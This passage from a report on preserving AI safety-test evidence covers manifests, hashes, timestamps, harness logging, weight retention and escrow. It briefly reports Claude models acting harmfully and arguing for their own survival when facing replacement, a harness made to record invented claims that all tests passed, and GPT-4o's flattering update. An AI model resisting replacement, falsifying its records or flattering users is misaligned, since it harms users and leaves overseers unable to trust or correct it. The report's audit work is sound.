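The HAL team reported some evidence that helps with switching to another judge. People checked at least 30 flagged transcripts for one rule on each of three benchmarks and agreed with GPT-5 on 87% to 100% of them. For one rule, the team also compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For example, if two judges agreed on 91% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.82.

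A reviewer can run a new judge on the transcripts that people labelled and check whether it agrees with their labels as often as GPT-5 did. But people checked only transcripts that GPT-5 had flagged, so nobody knows how many failures GPT-5 missed. If a newer judge flags twice as many transcripts, reviewers can't tell from those labels whether the extra flags are real failures or false alarms. Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by also having people label some unflagged transcripts and by saving the judge's explanations.

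Inspect has a command for grading a stored run again. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command uses the model recorded in the log unless the reviewer names another. If the log names a retired judge, the reviewer must choose a replacement, and the new scores come from the replacement. The command also runs the grading code named in the log, so UK AISI warns people to use it only on logs they trust. A reviewer who receives files from a stranger should read that code first.

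Archives of reasoning models can also lack the model's intermediate steps, because some APIs return only a summary of them or nothing at all. Nobody outside the provider can recover the missing text. If an agent charges the wrong credit card, the transcript shows the charge, but it may not show whether the model misread the customer's instructions or understood and ignored them. HAL recorded whether it had requested low, medium or high reasoning effort, but OpenAI does not disclose what those levels mean for its models.

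### Material that evaluators cannot publish

The most serious safety findings are often the hardest to share. If a model wrote working instructions for a poison, the response is the best evidence of the failure, but publishing it would spread the instructions. HAL's encryption would not prevent this, since anyone can download the decryption script.

Private information raises similar problems. Ghifiardi and Rachman's program removes passwords and other secrets from code before the model sees it. They tested the filter on 27 deliberately difficult examples and documented four gaps. An evaluator who uses such a filter on thousands of transcripts before publishing them should expect it to miss some secrets.

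Evaluators also withhold material to keep a test usable. The HAL team prepared a second set of papers for CORE-Bench and has not disclosed which ones it chose. This prevents developers from deliberately training their models on that set, but readers will be less able to check results on it.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the score for every item and restrict the full responses to reviewers with a good reason to see them. The public can then recompute the 3% figure from the earlier example, and a vetted reviewer can check whether the 30 answers were harmful. Someone has to decide on access requests for as long as the archive exists, and that is harder to guarantee than the storage, which costs $30.

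### What providers keep

Although providers process every request, their own logs are an unreliable backup in late 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported in August that Anthropic requires business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic wants the logs to detect attacks spread across several requests. It expected the rule to be unpopular with customers used to zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses.

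OpenAI is trying to detect the same kind of misuse without keeping the text. In August it was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with its first customers and planned a wider release in September. The system sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without revealing the prompts or responses behind it. Either the data stays on computers the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the key. These protections cover eligible business and API customers, but not people on free or individual paid ChatGPT plans.

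Under OpenAI's approach, the customer decides whether any evidence survives for a later reviewer. This is good for privacy, and a customer who keeps the files can still share them, but OpenAI has no copy to provide if the customer deletes them.

Anthropic's 30-day retention period is long enough to investigate an attack but much too short for most research or legal disputes. It is half the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises before it retires a model. If the chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice in March had used one of these models, and Anthropic deleted its logs after 30 days, the logs would be gone by the end of April. The model would still run until June, but an expert witness would need the patient's or the hospital's copy of the conversation to know what to test.

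## The manifest: a proposed record that a later reviewer could verify

A reviewer who receives 1,000 old responses has to know whether they are the originals, whether any are missing, and which model produced them. An evaluator can make this easier by adding a manifest, a structured list of what was tested, how and when, and which files hold the results.

Ku and Siddiqui proposed a detailed record of this kind, the Verification-Time Preservation Package, in August 2026. No developer, evaluator or regulator appears to have adopted it. The package is designed for decisions that a model helped to make, such as whether to permit or block an action, so it needs some adaptation for safety tests, though most of its fields carry over directly.

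### What goes into the package

The package identifies the model by provider and version, and by hosting service because services withdraw the same model on different dates. It also records the time of the requests, the settings, the tools the model could use, the instructions as far as the evaluator knows them, and any code the provider returned for its configuration.

The package must also include the raw responses, a hash of each file and the results of repeat runs, which measure how often the model answers the same request differently.

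Another field records whether the model is still available, in escrow with a third party, reproducible from open weights, scheduled for retirement, unavailable, or of unknown status. An evaluator who enters "in escrow" should also name the arrangement and its limits.

The package names who produced the decision (for a safety test, who ran it), who assembled the package and who verified it. A verifier can claim independence only if neither of the other two parties controls it, and it must sign its result with its own key. Ku and Siddiqui treat a check by a sister company as a different kind of assurance, not a slightly weaker form of independence.

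Finally, the evaluator lists what was not tested, which for the 1,000-request test might be other languages and jailbreaks. This is one of the easiest fields to fill in, and it keeps readers from assuming that the 3% figure covers those cases.

Ku and Siddiqui provide a template that software can check. The software can confirm that the signature field is filled in, but not that the signature is genuine or that two organisations are really separate. They therefore list further checks, such as tracing who controls the verifier's key. A package that fails a required check can't be labelled independently verified.

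### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

SHA-256, a common way to compute a hash, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. People can do this with MD5, an older method, so Ku and Siddiqui accept MD5 only as a label for old files.

An extra line break also changes a hash, so the manifest has to specify exactly which bytes each hash covers. The manifest can't contain a hash of its own full text, because adding the hash would change the text.

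Suppose somebody changes one of the 30 harmful answers to a refusal. The file would no longer match its hash in the manifest, but the same person could replace that hash too. A digital signature prevents outsiders from doing this unnoticed. The evaluator signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The evaluator could still alter the file, update the manifest and sign it again. An outside timestamp exposes such a change. The internet standard for timestamps, *RFC 3161* (Adams and colleagues, 2001), describes an authority that provides "proof-of-existence" for data at a particular time. The evaluator sends the authority the manifest's hash, and the authority adds the time and signs both. If the evaluator changes an answer after the model's shutdown, the new manifest can only get a timestamp later than the shutdown.

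The timestamping authority receives only a hash of the response files, so an evaluator can timestamp dangerous responses without revealing them. A vetted reviewer who later gets access to the files can confirm that they are the ones the evaluator timestamped.

| Tool | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has not changed since someone computed the hash | That the file is complete or true |
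| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this manifest | That the signer was honest |
| Outside timestamp | The manifest existed by a certain time | That the evaluator did not also make other versions |

The mislabelled model pairs in Siddiqui's approval experiment illustrate the first limit. Ku found that the published files matched the repository's checksums, and could reproduce the measurements from them. The checksums could not reveal the wrong labels because the files had not changed.

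Timestamps also don't prevent selective reporting. An evaluator could run the test five times, timestamp all five results and publish only the lowest. This is harder if the evaluator timestamps the request list, the grading rule and the number of planned runs before sending the first request, but they could still timestamp several plans and disclose only one.

Current evaluation tools leave most of this work to the evaluator. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that the evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI did not sign their results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing agents, also produces unsigned reports that anyone who handles them could edit. Its developers plan to add hashes and signatures.

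A stronger design would have the hardware sign a record of the model, as in the attestation schemes described earlier. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a public log. An agency would publish the hashes of the approved model, prompt and software in advance, and an outside verifier would compare them with the hardware's signed record. The agency could then not change its definition of the approved system without being noticed. But this design needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model, whereas an evaluator can sign and timestamp a manifest alone.

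### How many repeat runs are enough

A model that refuses a harmful request 30 times in a row may still answer it sometimes. If it answers 5% of the time, an evaluator who sends the request 30 times has about a one in five chance of seeing only refusals (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

The limits given earlier for 30 and 157 identical answers come from the Wilson interval. If all n repeats give the usual answer, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate of other answers is 1.96² / (n + 1.96²). This is about 11.4% for 30 repeats and just under 2.4% for 157.

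Ku and Siddiqui want evaluators to choose the number of repeats in advance, depending on how precise the claim has to be. An early draft of the proposal treated 30 repeats as enough for any test, but they dropped that rule, and they don't recommend 157 as a general rule either.

The formula also assumes that the repeats are independent. A hosted service may reuse stored work or send many requests to the same server, so 157 calls in one minute may be less informative than 157 calls over a week. An evaluator also cannot treat three repeats of each of 1,000 different requests as 3,000 repeats of one request, because some requests are much closer to the boundary between refusal and answer than others.

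For the 3% figure, repeating the whole list a few times is probably a better use of money because it directly measures how much the total varies. The 157 repeats are worth paying for when someone may later dispute a single response.

### Four kinds of claim

Ku and Siddiqui sort the claims people make about old decisions into four classes. The table gives the minimum evidence they propose for each.

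| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| *Record integrity*: these are the original files | A record fixed at the time, with its identity, date and origin, and a check that it is unchanged | Whether the contents are true |
| *Decision basis*: this is what the decision relied on | An intact record, plus the rules and context in force, the model version and the steps that led to the decision | What the model would have done with other input |
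| *Behavioural counterfactual*: a different input would have changed the answer | The model running under comparable conditions, or paired tests saved while it was available, with a plan fixed in advance, repeat runs and raw responses | The effect of changes nobody tested |
| *Generated explanation*: these are the grounds the model gave | Text labelled as the model's own, a rule fixed in advance for comparing meanings, and repeat runs of the explanation | Whether the text describes how the model actually reached its answer |

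For the 1,000-request test, the "decision" would be the evaluator's grading of each response. The first two classes then cover most of what a reader needs to check the 3% figure. A reader who wants to know whether a jailbreak would have raised that figure needs a behavioural counterfactual, which is available only if the evaluator ran the comparison before the shutdown.

Suppose the evaluator did, and sent each of 1,000 requests once without the jailbreak and once with it. The model answered 20 requests both times, 10 only without the jailbreak and 40 only with it. The number of requests answered rose from 30 to 60 with the jailbreak, a difference of 3 percentage points. A simple 95% interval for paired results is 30 ± 1.96 × √(40 + 10 − 30²/1,000) requests, or about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

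Ku and Siddiqui would accept this finding only if the interval excluded zero and its lower end exceeded the smallest difference that matters, a threshold the evaluator had set beforehand. The jailbreak's effect passes with a threshold of 1 point but is "inconclusive" with a threshold of 2 points, which does not mean that the jailbreak had no effect. The evaluator must also have fixed the method before seeing the results, because otherwise the evaluator could easily pick a threshold of 1.5 points to suit the results.

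The separate class for explanations is sensible because models' stated reasons vary more than their decisions. In Siddiqui's experiment, the two Llama models kept the same decision but changed the wording of the reason in 38 of 100 combinations of model and case. The two GPT-OSS models did so in 22 of 100. Ku compared only the exact text, so many of these changes may not have affected the meaning.

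### An example manifest for the 1,000-request test

The model, dates and results in this manifest are invented, and a real one would give each hash in full.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and host | example-2-2026-02-10, on the developer's own API |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:12 to 11:40 UTC |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 900 tokens per response, other defaults unknown |
| Instructions and tools | No system prompt from the evaluator, provider's hidden instructions unknown, no tools |
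| Request list | requests.jsonl, 1,000 rows, hash 7c1e…, timestamped 2 March |
| Grading rule and judge | rule.txt, hash 09ab…, timestamped 2 March, with the judge's exact snapshot |
| Responses | responses.jsonl, 1,000 rows, hash e45d… |
| Scores | scores.csv, 1,000 rows, hash 51f0…, 30 answered |
| Repeat runs | Whole list sent twice more, 27 and 34 answered, repeats.jsonl, 2,000 rows, hash b830… |
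| Availability | Scheduled for retirement on 15 June 2026, as of 3 March |
| Verifier | A university laboratory that neither the evaluator nor the developer controls, signed 5 March |
| Never tested | Other languages, jailbreaks, images, conversations of more than one message |
| Manifest | Signed by the evaluator and timestamped 5 March |

A reviewer who receives these files in 2028 first checks the signatures and timestamp on the manifest. The timestamp is from before 15 June 2026, so nobody has changed the manifest since the model was switched off. The reviewer then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the one listed in the manifest.

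Next, the reviewer matches each request to its response. If the evaluator had deleted three unfavorable responses before computing the hash, the hash would still match, but three requests on the list of 2 March would have no response. The reviewer also asks the laboratory to confirm that the signing key belongs to it and to explain what it did. If the laboratory only received the finished files, its signature shows that those files were consistent, not that it saw the model produce them.

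The reviewer can now count the 30 answers and regrade the responses with the saved rule. The repeat runs gave 27 and 34, so the published figure was not unusually low or high. If a lawyer asks whether the model would have refused the same requests in Swahili, the manifest shows that nobody tested this.

All these checks would also succeed if the evaluator had invented the 1,000 responses on 3 March and then hashed, signed and timestamped them.

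### Who else recorded the test

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this last problem in agent harnesses. A harness is the software that passes messages between an agent's model and its tools, and it usually also writes the record of the run. The evaluator's script has the same role in the 1,000-request test.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added an invented statement that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

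Records can also have unintentional gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply if the model asks for several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 were missing from the saved records, which still looked complete.

Careful reading is of limited help. The researchers changed one thing in each of 115 records and showed readers the altered and original versions separately.

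| Reader | Altered records noticed | Originals wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the originals as altered. The researchers had screened the alterations to ensure they were hard to spot, so readers would probably do better with more obvious ones.

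A second log worked much better. Working from outside the harness, Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files it changed. They compared this log with the harness's own record. Events missing from the harness's record were omissions, and any that appeared only there were inventions or changes.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any runs. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On two more harnesses, added later under the same rules, it found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms. The outside log needs to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, though the researchers' own version took up 2.78 times as much.

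An operator who controls both logs could still falsify them. As a further check, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the strictest test, each within 24 hours of the call. Every copy matched the outside log byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, which receive responses piece by piece as the model writes them, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, but every returned copy matched.

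The study covers five harnesses and 14 short programming tasks, and checks one provider's stored copies. But the principle should apply even better to the 1,000-request test, where every result comes from a simple exchange between a script and a model. The laboratory in the example could run the outside log itself, or retrieve the provider's copies on the day of the test and hash them. Either way, the evaluator could not invent responses without help from the laboratory or the provider.

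A reviewer in 2028 can't count on doing this, since providers may delete their copies after 30 days or keep none. The copies also don't show which weights produced the responses, so the reviewer still relies on the model name the provider gave.

### Checklists and shared formats

Many evaluators won't do all this, and for a low-stakes test they probably shouldn't have to. Dong and colleagues, who counted the research papers that depend on withdrawn models, propose four items that authors should report about any hosted model:

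- *Access*: the provider, the service and region, the API version, and whether the model had memory, web search or other tools.
- *Deprecation status*: whether the model is still available and when it will retire, with the date on which the authors checked.
- *Plan for replication after retirement*: the raw outputs, a named open-weight substitute with its own results, or a statement that exact replication will be impossible.
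- *Usage and cost*: for example, the number of calls and tokens and the approximate price.

Of the three options for replication, only the raw outputs let a reader grade the original responses again. An open-weight substitute has the same weakness as a successor model. A statement that replication will be impossible satisfies the item but preserves nothing. For safety findings, it would be better to require the outputs, at least under restricted access, and treat the other options as additions.

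Dong and colleagues want the existing checklist for language-processing research to include such items. They say reviewers should not reject papers over the answers, partly to protect researchers with small budgets.

Shared file formats are already more widely used. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format and public database for evaluation results, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026. By 4 May the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Each record lists who ran the test, the model tested, the settings and the scores. The evaluator can attach a file of individual responses, and the record can then include that file's hash and row count. Contributors cannot overwrite accepted records and must publish corrections separately.

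Individual responses can reveal errors that a score does not show. Batzner and colleagues reran old Stanford HELM tests on their own computers and compared the results item by item. In one reasoning test, the official responses from Pythia, an open-weight model, were empty and had scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it gave answers, and some were correct. A reader with only the official score would have blamed the model for what was probably a fault in the service that ran it.

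The format can't supply details that nobody reported. More than 98% of the results in the database don't identify the service that hosted the model. Much of the data comes from published papers, which often leave this out.

| Scheme | Raw responses | File hashes | Signature | Retirement status | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation package | Required | Yes | Required from an independent verifier | Yes | No known adopter |
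| Dong and colleagues' items | One of three options | No | No | Yes | Proposed |
| Every Eval Ever | Optional | Yes, for the response file | No | No standard field | More than 200,000 results |

Other projects build on the same idea. *Evaluation Cards* presents 101,843 evaluation results together with information about gaps in their documentation. OpenEval organises its database by test item and keeps each item with the models' responses.

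Every Eval Ever is probably the easiest starting point for most evaluators because it has converters for Inspect and HELM logs. An evaluator can convert the log, attach the responses, and sign and timestamp both files. The retirement date and the list of untested questions can go in the format's space for additional details.

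## Anthropic's promise to keep the weights, and what other developers offer

A manifest helps a reviewer check old responses, but nobody can ask a retired model new questions without its weights. For a closed model, only the developer has them. Anthropic has publicly promised to keep its models' weights. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* of having seen nothing comparable from other AI companies at the time, and no other developer of closed models is known to have made an equally broad promise since.

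### What Anthropic promised

On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The same promise covers models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The wording seems to include models Anthropic had already retired, such as Claude 1, withdrawn in November 2024.

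Anthropic does not define "significant" internal use, so the promise may leave out versions that the company tested but never released. Some of the published dangerous-capability scores for Claude Opus 4.7 may come from such versions. An auditor who questioned one of those scores could not be sure that Anthropic still had the version that produced it.

When Anthropic deprecates a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and writes a post-deployment report. It records any preferences the model expresses about future models but doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic then provided both.

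The interviews are weak evidence about safety. They record what a model wrote when Anthropic's staff questioned it, and several people who knew Sonnet 3.6 well found its neutral answers unconvincing. One suggested outside interviewers, because recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic employees. thezvi doubts that either kind of interview shows a model's "real" preferences, but would use both. The post-deployment reports may be more useful to an auditor, since they include Anthropic's own analysis of how people used the model, but Anthropic has promised only to preserve them, not to publish them.

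Anthropic gives four reasons for reducing the harm that retirements do:

- *Safety*: in tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- *Users*: some people value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- *Research*: there is still much to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones.
- *Model welfare*: models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

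Only the research reason is directly about evidence, but the safety reason also depends on evidence. Anthropic's example is Claude Opus 4, which argued for its own survival in fictional scenarios and misbehaved when it had no ethical way to secure it. Anthropic retired that model on 15 June 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat those scenarios through Anthropic's standard API.

### What an auditor would still lack

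The commitment gives outsiders no right to use the stored weights. Anthropic decides whether to run a retired model, for whom and on what terms. An auditor whose results might embarrass the company would depend on its goodwill.

Outsiders also can't check that the weights are intact. A published hash of each model's weights would let anyone who later gained access check them, but Anthropic mentions neither hashes nor backup copies in its commitment.

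Anthropic's promise also covers only the weights, not the rest of the served system. To repeat a refusal test run on Fable 5 before Anthropic added its new safety filter, a reviewer would need the old configuration, including the system prompt, filters and serving software. Anthropic could archive these along with the weights, and the prompts and settings would take up almost no space.

Anthropic doesn't say what would happen to the weights if it went bankrupt or another company bought it. thezvi argues that it would be practical for Anthropic to commit to having someone else take over the weights, which would mean arranging a custodian in advance. Until Anthropic does that, the promise is a statement on a web page that it can revise, like the notice periods discussed earlier.

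### Continued access to Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic announced that paying users could keep using the model on its website and that others could request API access, which it intended to grant "liberally". Anthropic also started a newsletter for the model's essays after the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections.

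A reviewer with API access can therefore still repeat an old test of Opus 3 or try a new jailbreak on it. Anthropic made no similar promise for other models, and it retired seven more between February and the end of November.

Anthropic's help page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a programme that normally gives successful applicants $1,000 in API credits for work on AI safety. The credits cover only Anthropic's standard models, so the programme doesn't appear to give access to other retired models.

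Participants in the programme still have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, so sending the 1,000 harmful requests from the earlier example could trigger enforcement against a researcher's account. Anthropic can exempt researchers who already work closely with one of its employees, and it runs a separate bounty programme for people who study jailbreaks. Independent critics are less likely to have a collaborator inside the company, so the exemption favours researchers with ties to the company, whose findings outsiders would most want checked independently.

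Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because it was interesting to study and partly because many users loved its character. An auditor who wanted to check past studies might have preferred Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the judges in Larsen's study of refusals, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many medical papers used.

### What the other developers offer

OpenAI doesn't say in its list of shutdowns whether it keeps the weights of retired models. It tested ChatGPT's August version in October 2025, so it has kept some of these weights for a while.

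OpenAI says customers may "in some cases" be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by reserving dedicated capacity, which means paying for servers that run the model for them. Customers must ask the sales team, and OpenAI publishes no price, minimum period or conditions. A company defending itself in court might pay for this, but a university group probably could not afford it. An auditor might do better to ask a customer who already has such capacity to run the test.

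Most ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, but OpenAI let business and education customers keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. That gave them seven more weeks to save evidence.

Google has sometimes redirected requests for a retired model to another model. According to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of shutdowns based on the providers' own pages, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December 2026, at the newer model's price. This keeps customers' software running but gives a reviewer no access to the old model.

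Meta, xAI and Mistral have released some of their models for download, so people can keep running them even if the developer stops serving them. A reviewer with enough hardware could still test two of the withdrawn models in Facchini's study of investment decisions, Mistral Large 2411 and DeepSeek-V3.1, because their weights are public. Nobody outside Google can still test Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the study also used.

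| Developer | Public promise to keep retired weights | Known ways to reach a retired model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for the company's lifetime | Opus 3 only, for paying users or on request |
| OpenAI | None known | Dedicated capacity for some customers |
| Google DeepMind | None known | None known for Gemini |
| Meta | None known | Downloaded weights of Llama models |
| xAI | None known | Downloaded weights of Grok-1 and Grok 2 |
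| Mistral | None known | Downloaded weights of some models |

### Storing a model and keeping it ready

Storing weights is cheap. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. At the price assumed earlier, 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, one copy costs $300 a year to store, and three copies cost $900.

Running the model requires fast memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes, has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough to hold the weights and a modest amount of working data. Chip rental prices vary widely, but at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or $210,240 a year, about 700 times the cost of storing one copy. If each parameter took two bytes, the model would need twice the storage and two servers, so the ratio would stay the same.

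Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow "roughly linearly" with their number. Whether this is a strong argument depends on which costs grow. Total cost can be written roughly as

C = aT + bN

where T is the total number of requests, N is the number of models, a is the cost of answering a request and b is the cost of keeping one model ready. When a company retires a model, most of its users move to another one, so T hardly changes. The company mainly saves b.

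On 3 December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 models in service and 20 retired ones, counting each version separately. Bringing back all 20 would more than double the bill if every model cost the same to serve, but old models would attract far less traffic. Anthropic publishes neither its server numbers nor the sizes of its models, so the server numbers here are invented. Suppose the current models use 500 servers each, 9,000 in total, and each retired model needs two, so that one can fail without interrupting the service. The retired models would then add 40 servers, or 0.4%, at a cost of about $8.4 million a year. In this example, the added cost grows linearly with the number of retired models but stays small compared with the total.

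The calculation leaves out the work of engineers, who have to keep each old model running as the company changes its software, fixes security holes and replaces its chips. Two servers would also not be enough when many researchers run large experiments at once, as they tend to do, for example, before a conference deadline. thezvi accepts that these costs are real but cannot estimate them even to within a factor of ten. Chips are also scarce, and a server reserved for occasional use by researchers could be serving paying customers.

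Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable against keeping every old model publicly available at normal speed, but it is much weaker against occasional access for audits, because auditors can wait.

Some people who discussed the commitment suggested restarting old models from time to time because the models might have an interest in survival, but the idea arguably suits auditors better. Running the trillion-parameter model for one day every three months would take 96 hours of server time a year and cost $2,304, about 1% of the price of keeping it ready all year. At 8,000 tokens a minute, the server could generate 1,000 responses of 500 tokens each in about an hour, so reviewers could run about 20 such tests in a day.

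Critics object that occasional restarts would cost nearly as much as continuous service and bring few of its benefits. They have a point about the engineering work, because the software has to run on the day of the restart. But a developer could keep a frozen copy of the old software on machines with no internet connection, which would reduce the need for updates until the chips wore out. A restart would also show whether the stored weights still load, and staff could run Miao and colleagues' identity test on the model.

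### The proposal to release GPT-4o as an archive

A developer that publishes a retired model's weights no longer has to pay to serve it. On 7 October 2026, a GPT-4o supporter who posts on X as BlueBeba asked OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the proposal, which would let OpenAI keep the training data, training methods and internal tools secret.

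The proposal followed a long campaign to save the model. A petition to keep GPT-4o available, which began in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. A February 2026 petition to release its weights for non-commercial research had 472. The second petition is newer, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most supporters wanted the product itself rather than an archive. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise publicly not to delete them. 量子位 found that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's recent demands.

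Publishing GPT-4o's weights would give reviewers more access than any other arrangement described here. They could run the model without OpenAI's permission, examine its internals and ask new questions for as long as someone kept a copy.

But OpenAI could never take the weights back once it released them. Competitors might learn trade secrets from them, and users could train the model further to remove its refusals. BlueBeba complains that OpenAI considers GPT-4o too outdated to serve yet too valuable to release. GPT-4o could be both, because an old model may share design features with current ones.

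The safety case for release is also weaker than the coalition suggests. The coalition cites OpenAI's August 2024 safety report, which rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings predate the version the coalition wants by seven months, so they do not show that the later version was equally safe. Families have been suing OpenAI since August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed that November allege that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated users. These cases make an unrestricted release harder to defend, but also give courts a reason to want the model preserved.

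Other companies have shown more public support for open weights than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed an open letter on the subject. However, supporting open models in general doesn't commit a company to publishing the weights of its retired closed models.

### Preservation for users, for models and for audits

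Many people who campaign for preservation have reasons other than audits. Some GPT-4o users relied on it at work, while others saw it as a companion. Some of Claude's supporters believe that the models' own preferences deserve respect. The programmer Simon Willison, whom thezvi quotes, dismisses the welfare argument as science fiction but fully supports archiving weights.

Users and auditors also need to know which model is answering. In September 2025, GPT-4o users noticed that ChatGPT was sending emotional or sensitive conversations to a different model, and they petitioned OpenAI to stop. OpenAI said the change was a safety measure. An auditor would want a record of that routing because GPT-4o's weights alone cannot reproduce what those users saw.

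But the groups want different versions. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users and agree with dangerous decisions, then withdrew it a few days later. The coalition's March version predates that update. A reviewer who wanted to understand what went wrong would need the April version, which few users would want back.

Welfare and audit can also conflict over how people use a preserved model. An auditor might need to send Claude Opus 3 thousands of abusive messages or try to make it behave badly, and someone concerned for its welfare might object. Janus, a researcher whom thezvi quotes, reports that Opus 3 worries about people creating corrupted versions of itself and prefers trustworthy stewards to an open release. Auditors could accept that arrangement if the stewards allowed unwelcome tests.

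The coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete GPT-4o, avoids most of these disputes. Such a promise would not reveal trade secrets or commit OpenAI to any particular kind of testing. Storing one copy would cost about $300 a year even if the model had a trillion parameters.

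## Escrow: placing the model or its records with a third party

A developer that keeps a retired model's weights also decides who may test them. In an escrow arrangement, an outside organisation would hold the model, or the records of its tests, and release them on terms agreed in advance. Reviewers would then depend less on the company whose model they are evaluating.

### Siddiqui's proposal

Siddiqui, who compiled the census of 22 model retirements, argues for "evidentiary model escrow" in *The Retiring Witness* (2026). People may have to defend a decision long after the model that helped them make it has been retired.

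In their later joint paper, Ku and Siddiqui leave it to whoever arranges the escrow to decide what the developer deposits, with whom, and for how long, and who may ask for the model to be run. Depositing records can preserve existing evidence and saved comparisons, but running the model again requires the weights, which either a neutral holder or the developer could keep.

### Depositing only the records

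For the 1,000-request test, a deposit of records could work like this:

1. On the day of the test, the evaluator sends the holder the requests, responses, scores, grading rule and signed manifest.
2. The holder recomputes the hashes, checks that every request has a response, and issues a dated receipt.
3. The agreement states how long the holder keeps the files and who may apply to see them, such as courts, regulators and vetted researchers.
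4. A later reviewer applies, and the holder sends copies or lets the reviewer read the files on its premises.

The reviewer can recompute the 3% figure and grade the responses again, but cannot repeat the test or ask the model anything new. The reviewer also has to trust that the holder will keep the files safe and that the evaluator did not invent them. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, a post on LessWrong, suggests reducing the risk of invented files by having the developer use the hardware attestation described earlier to vouch for complete transcripts of its published safety tests.

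US drug rules already require testers to keep evidence. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually has to show that the body absorbs it much like the original, and often hires a testing firm to run the study. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Retention of bioequivalence samples* requires the testing firm to keep reserve samples of both drugs. A manufacturer that runs the study itself keeps its own samples, so the holder is not always independent.

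The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the duty after a scandal over generic drugs in the 1980s. According to FDA's *Guidance for Industry*, the aim was to deter bias and fraud by manufacturers and study sponsors. Several details would suit an AI archive:

- *Selection*: the manufacturer should not set the reserve samples aside itself. The FDA wants the testing firm to pick them at random from the shipment, so the manufacturer can't supply a better batch for later checks.
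- *Release*: the firm must hand the samples over when the FDA asks, with a signed assurance that they came from the supply used in the study.
- *Storage*: under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 320.38*, the firm may use an independent storage company if it tells the study's sponsor where the samples are.
- *Closure*: a firm that goes out of business must transfer its samples to an independent third party.
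- *Period*: the samples must last at least five years after the FDA approves the drug.

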